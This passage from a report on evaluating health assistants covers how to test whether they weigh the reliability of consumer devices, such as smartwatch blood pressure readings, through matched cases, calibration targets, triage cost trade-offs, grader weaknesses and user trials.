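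RubricsTree, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research, comes closer, with more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for judging assistants that use personal health data. A panel of eight health researchers and engineers, led by a physician, developed the criteria while reviewing about 4,000 real user queries. The criteria form a tree that runs from broad abilities down to specific checks. For each query, a language model selects the relevant branches, and a grading model marks each criterion on those branches as met or unmet. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets.

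RubricsTree agreed with six human experts much more closely than the older Google framework from Winslow and colleagues did. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, RubricsTree scored 0.79 on individual criteria and the older framework scored 0.43. However, only one of the six experts was a physician, and the panel partly overlapped with the one that wrote the criteria.

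In one experiment, researchers replaced users' true measurements, including blood pressure readings, with plausible false ones and generated new replies. The RubricsTree grader scored the new reply below the original in at least 97% of cases. This shows that the grader marks down replies built on false data, but not that an assistant can suspect the data is false. When a watch is biased, a grader has no true record to compare against.

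Google has not yet released the full list of criteria, so outsiders can't check whether any of them covers device validation. Even if one does, it may have little effect on the score. If ten equally weighted criteria apply to a reply and only one concerns the device, a reply that accepts the watch's 168/104 without question but meets the other nine still scores 90%.

### Building matched cases

A test of whether an assistant doubts device readings appropriately should start from a base case and change one detail at a time. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) used this method to look for bias. It added a single phrase about a patient detail, such as housing or insurance, and compared the model's answers with and without the phrase. Any difference was a fault, because the phrase had no bearing on urgency. A test involving device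 readings, like the paired training examples, also needs changes that should alter the answer.

Suppose the base case is a 52-year-old man with no diagnosis who asks whether to worry about his blood pressure. The device is either a validated upper-arm cuff or an optical watch with no known test. It shows 168/104 or 118/76, and he has either no symptoms or crushing chest pain. That makes eight versions. Clinicians would set the final answers, but earlier sections suggest these:

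| Device and reading | No symptoms | Crushing chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Cuff, 168/104 | Repeat the reading, and contact a doctor this week if it stays high | Emergency call |
| Watch, 168/104 | Check with a validated cuff within a day or two | Emergency call |
| Cuff, 118/76 | Nothing urgent; the reading is reassuring | Emergency call |
| Watch, 118/76 | Nothing urgent, but the reading doesn't rule out high blood pressure | Emergency call |

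The right-hand column tests whether a model gives less urgent advice because a reading is normal or the device is poor. The bottom row tests for false reassurance, which a test with only alarming readings would miss.

Each base case also needs a control version that changes only an irrelevant detail, such as the brand name, to test whether the model's response depends on reputation.

The test should have two forms. In the first, the message describes an invented device and includes the evidence about it, so the model only has to weigh that evidence. In the second, the device is real and the model has to find the evidence itself. A model that does well on the first form but badly on the second needs a better search tool, and more training in weighing readings wouldn't help it much.

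Forty base cases with eight versions each would produce 320 messages. The cases should cover other measures, such as oxygen readings on dark skin and irregular-rhythm alerts, and the people whom current benchmarks neglect, including older and pregnant users. Rajkomar and colleagues recommend publishing a profile of every benchmark's questions, just as researchers report who took part in a clinical trial.

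### Taking the correct weight from validation studies

Validation studies can show how much weight to give a reading if the test question matches what the studies measure. They compare readings taken at nearly the same moment, so the assistant should be asked to estimate the probability that a trained observer with a cuff would have found a systolic pressure of at least 140 at the time of the reading. An estimate of the user's average over the coming week would also depend on how much their blood pressure varies.

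The table below gives the answers for someone from a population that averages 125, with a standard deviation of 15. The cuff has no bias, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8. The untested watch is equally likely to be as good as the cuff or to have errors with a standard deviation of 25. The last device resembles the KC08.

| Device | Chance of 140 or more if it shows 168 | If it shows 118 |
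|---|---|---|
| Validated cuff | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Watch with no known test | 49% | 4% |
| Watch whose readings don't follow blood pressure | 16% | 16% |

The 16% in the last row is the share of that population with a systolic pressure of 140 or more, because the watch adds no information.

A model's answer might differ from these figures only because it is based on a different population, so the message should state how common high blood pressure is among people like the user. Comparing the model's answers to two versions of the same case also helps, because an unusual starting assumption affects both.

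### When nobody has tested the device, or experts disagree

The 49% depends on a guess that half of untested watches are good. If only 20% were good, the answer would be 42%, and if 80% were, it would be 66%. A fair test would accept any answer from 42% to 66%. It should also require the model to say that it found no test of the device, since a model could reach 49% by luck. Where published studies of a device conflict, evaluators can calculate an answer from each study and accept the range between them.

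Clinicians have to set the correct urgency. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a useful procedure in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone, then asked three physicians to judge each version independently and took the majority answer. They also required that no physician see two versions of the same case, because anyone who saw both would notice what had changed and might answer accordingly.

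If each physician may read only one version of a given case, eight versions with three readings each would require 24 physicians, although the same 24 could read one version of every base case. Gourabathina and colleagues seem not to have managed this for every case, since ten physicians supplied about 15 readings of some cases.

Physicians will disagree about how urgent some cases are. One option is to revise the scenarios until they agree, as the three doctors who wrote the scenarios for Bean and colleagues did. This gives clear answers but tends to remove borderline cases, which are often where users most need help. Another option is to accept a second level of urgency where physicians split, and to report exact and acceptable answers separately. The choice can change a model's score considerably. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large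 language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave the exact level in 77% of its responses and an acceptable one in 89%.

If the three physicians each choose a different urgency level, the case has no correct answer and shouldn't count towards missed emergencies or over-referral. It can still show whether the model gives the same advice each time.

### What to measure

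| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Response to the device | Change in the stated probability when only the device changes, compared with the change that the evidence supports |
| Missed emergencies | Share of urgent cases in which the advice was not urgent enough |
| Over-referral | Share of non-urgent cases in which the advice was too urgent |
| Calibration | Gap between the stated probabilities and the correct ones, reported separately for each kind of device |
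| Consistency | Share of repeated runs of the same message that give the same level of urgency |

In the 168/104 case, replacing the cuff with the untested watch should lower the stated probability by about 50 points. A model that gives 95% for the cuff and 92% for the watch treats both devices as reliable, while one that gives 50% and 47% treats both as unreliable. The probability falls by only 3 points in each case, so this measure detects both faults, and the calibration figures show which one a model has.

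A small change may also be noise. Language models can give different answers to identical messages, even at settings meant to prevent it. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, measured this by sending a sample of 500 cases to a model twice, unchanged. If a model's stated probability typically varies by 6 points between identical runs, a 3-point difference between devices doesn't show that the model treats them differently.

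Designers should be careful about combining repeated runs. Gourabathina and colleagues ran each model three times and used the majority answer, which suits a study of the model's typical judgement. But suppose a model recommends emergency care for a heart attack in 90% of runs. The majority answer from three runs would be right about 97% of the time, but a user gets only one reply and would have a 10% chance of getting bad advice.

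A model with good average accuracy may still answer inconsistently when the wording changes. Of the five models Gourabathina and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, an older model, was the most accurate at 92%, slightly above the physicians. Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the patient's message became more emotional or colloquial. A test of whether an assistant doubts a device's reading should therefore include calm and frightened versions of the same message.

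Running the same cases more times doesn't make up for having too few cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues had only four emergency cases, so one disputed case could change their result substantially.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 urgent cases and 900 non-urgent ones. Model A catches 95 of the urgent cases but needlessly refers 450 of the non-urgent ones. Model B catches 80 and needlessly refers 45. Which model does less harm depends on how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed urgent case.

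| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases missed | 5 | 20 |
| Needless referrals | 450 | 45 |
| Total if a miss costs 20 referrals | 5 × 20 + 450 = 550 | 20 × 20 + 45 = **445** |
| Total if a miss costs 50 referrals | 5 × 50 + 450 = **700** | 20 × 50 + 45 = 1,045 |

Model A makes 15 fewer misses than model B but 405 more needless referrals, so the two are equally good if one miss does as much harm as 27 needless referrals (405 divided by 15). A is better if a miss does more harm than that, and B is better if it does less. Publishing this break-even point lets readers apply their own judgement about the harms.

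B gives the right answer in 93.5% of cases and A in 54.5%. But accuracy counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary appointment as equal mistakes, so using it alone would have hidden the trade-off between them.

The better model depends on the mix of cases as well as the weights. A test needs many urgent cases to measure misses precisely, but urgent cases are much rarer among real users. If only 10 in 1,000 users had an urgent problem and each model kept the same error rates, A would miss 0.5 of them on average and B would miss 2. A would make 495 needless referrals and B about 50. The break-even point would be 297 needless referrals per miss, so a developer who thinks a miss is as bad as 50 needless referrals should choose B for these users, even though the test set favours A. Developers should recalculate the totals for the expected mix of users before choosing a model.

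The calculation also gives every needless referral the same weight. If most of A's were to a pharmacist and most of B's were to an emergency department, each level of care would need its own weight in the totals.

### What model graders miss

A grading model can score thousands of replies cheaply, but it may miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took an OpenAI model's replies to health questions and used another model to insert one medical error into a copy of each. They then graded both versions with the benchmark's rubric. On HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the original reply won 60% of the comparisons on HealthBench, where 50% would mean that the grading was no better than chance at identifying the original.

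Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the pairs, and about 80% of their verdicts were that the planted error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least often. For example, a rubric might require only that a reply give a blood pressure target, so the reply would still pass if the target were changed from 130/80 to 135/85.

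A claim about a device's accuracy is a similar kind of detail. If a criterion only requires the reply to mention the watch's limits, "this could be off by 2 points" will pass as easily as "this could be off by 20". Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics work best when a criterion specifies the fact to check, which is another reason to give the grader the device's error figures.

Searching for evidence can help catch errors that nobody anticipated. The researchers tried a program that splits a reply into claims and looks each one up. In 380 pairs of replies that the rubrics had scored equally, it caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies, and nobody checked which of those flags were justified. The program is better suited to choosing replies for a clinician to review than to scoring them.

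The matched cases need less judgement from a grader because the stated probability is a number and the urgency is one of a few levels. But the assistant should first reply freely, since newer models' triage advice changed when researchers forced them to pick a letter. The test can then ask for the probability in a separate message, and a clinician or a checked grading model can assign the free reply an urgency level. The test should assess both the free reply and the probability, because a model could tell the user that they have stage 2 hypertension and then state 49% when asked.

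### Invented patients and single messages

The benchmarks with reusable scoring that Mirhosseini and Sefidgar examined all allow only one reply, so they cannot test whether an assistant asks which watch the user has. One of the eight benchmarks labels questions that need clarification as unanswerable.

A longer test could give a second model a fact sheet and have it play the user. The opening message would describe the device only as "my watch", and the simulated user would reveal the model name, the recent walk or the eleven lower readings if asked. This would show whether the assistant asks useful questions and whether it gives safe advice before it has the answers.

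However, simulated users are too cooperative. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial of medical chatbots with language models in place of the human participants. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Scores on exam questions were even less predictive. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it for that condition got the right answer.

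Real users may also describe their devices incorrectly or incompletely. They may give the name on the strap instead of the model, say the watch is "FDA approved" because the seller said so, or forget when they last calibrated it.

### What a trial with real users would add

A trial could recruit people who already own a device and have a question about one of its readings. The researchers would randomly assign each person to an ordinary assistant or to one trained to weigh device evidence, and record what the participants did over the next two weeks. Participants would then measure their blood pressure with a validated upper-arm cuff for a week, or wear an ECG patch instead if they had asked about an irregular-rhythm alert.

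Unlike written cases, this would show whether users followed the advice and provide real outcomes for judging the assistant's probabilities. If the assistant had told each of 100 people that they had a 70% chance of having high blood pressure, about 70 of them should turn out to have it.

Everyone has to take the cuff readings, including people whose watches showed normal values. If the researchers measured only people with alarming readings, they would miss those the assistant had falsely reassured.

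If the researchers hand out cuffs at the start, they can't learn whether the assistant would have persuaded people to get a measurement, but if they wait two weeks, someone with dangerously high blood pressure may go without care. One solution is to measure everyone at enrolment with a cuff that hides the result from the participant and sends it to the study's clinicians, who contact anyone with a dangerous reading.

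A trial like this would need to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure would get a proper measurement after using the ordinary assistant, and 55% after using the new one. The trial would need about 170 such people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one volunteer in five has undiagnosed high blood pressure, it would need about 1,700 volunteers in total.

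Even then, the trial would provide almost no evidence about missed emergencies. If one volunteer in 1,000 had an emergency, the trial would include about two such cases. Written cases are therefore the only practical way to test emergency advice before release, though the trial is the better test of everyday advice.

A gradual release between these two stages can reveal other problems. In the staged release of the Fitbit feature, for example, Winslow and colleagues found faults that earlier testing had missed. But without confirmatory measurements, user feedback can't show which readings were wrong, because a user who has been falsely reassured has no reason to complain.

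### Keeping the test current

Device evidence changes faster than most medical knowledge, so designers should record the device model, the software version and the date of the evidence separately from the user's message in each case. When a new study appears, they can then recalculate the correct probability without rewriting the case. They should also include cases about such changes, such as one in which a watch passed its test before an update changed its algorithm.

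Models may also learn the test's answers during training. Winslow and colleagues note the concern that many language models have trained on public benchmarks, which inflates their scores. Designers can reduce this problem with code that generates a new device name and new error figures for every run, then calculates the correct answer from the formula. Cases about real devices are harder to protect, so they should publish some as examples and keep the rest private.

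A developer should rerun the test whenever the model, its instructions or its search tool changes, and keep some cases fixed so that scores remain comparable over time. If the developer replaces the grading model, the new grader should first rescore a sample of old replies, because a stricter grader could give an unchanged assistant lower scores.
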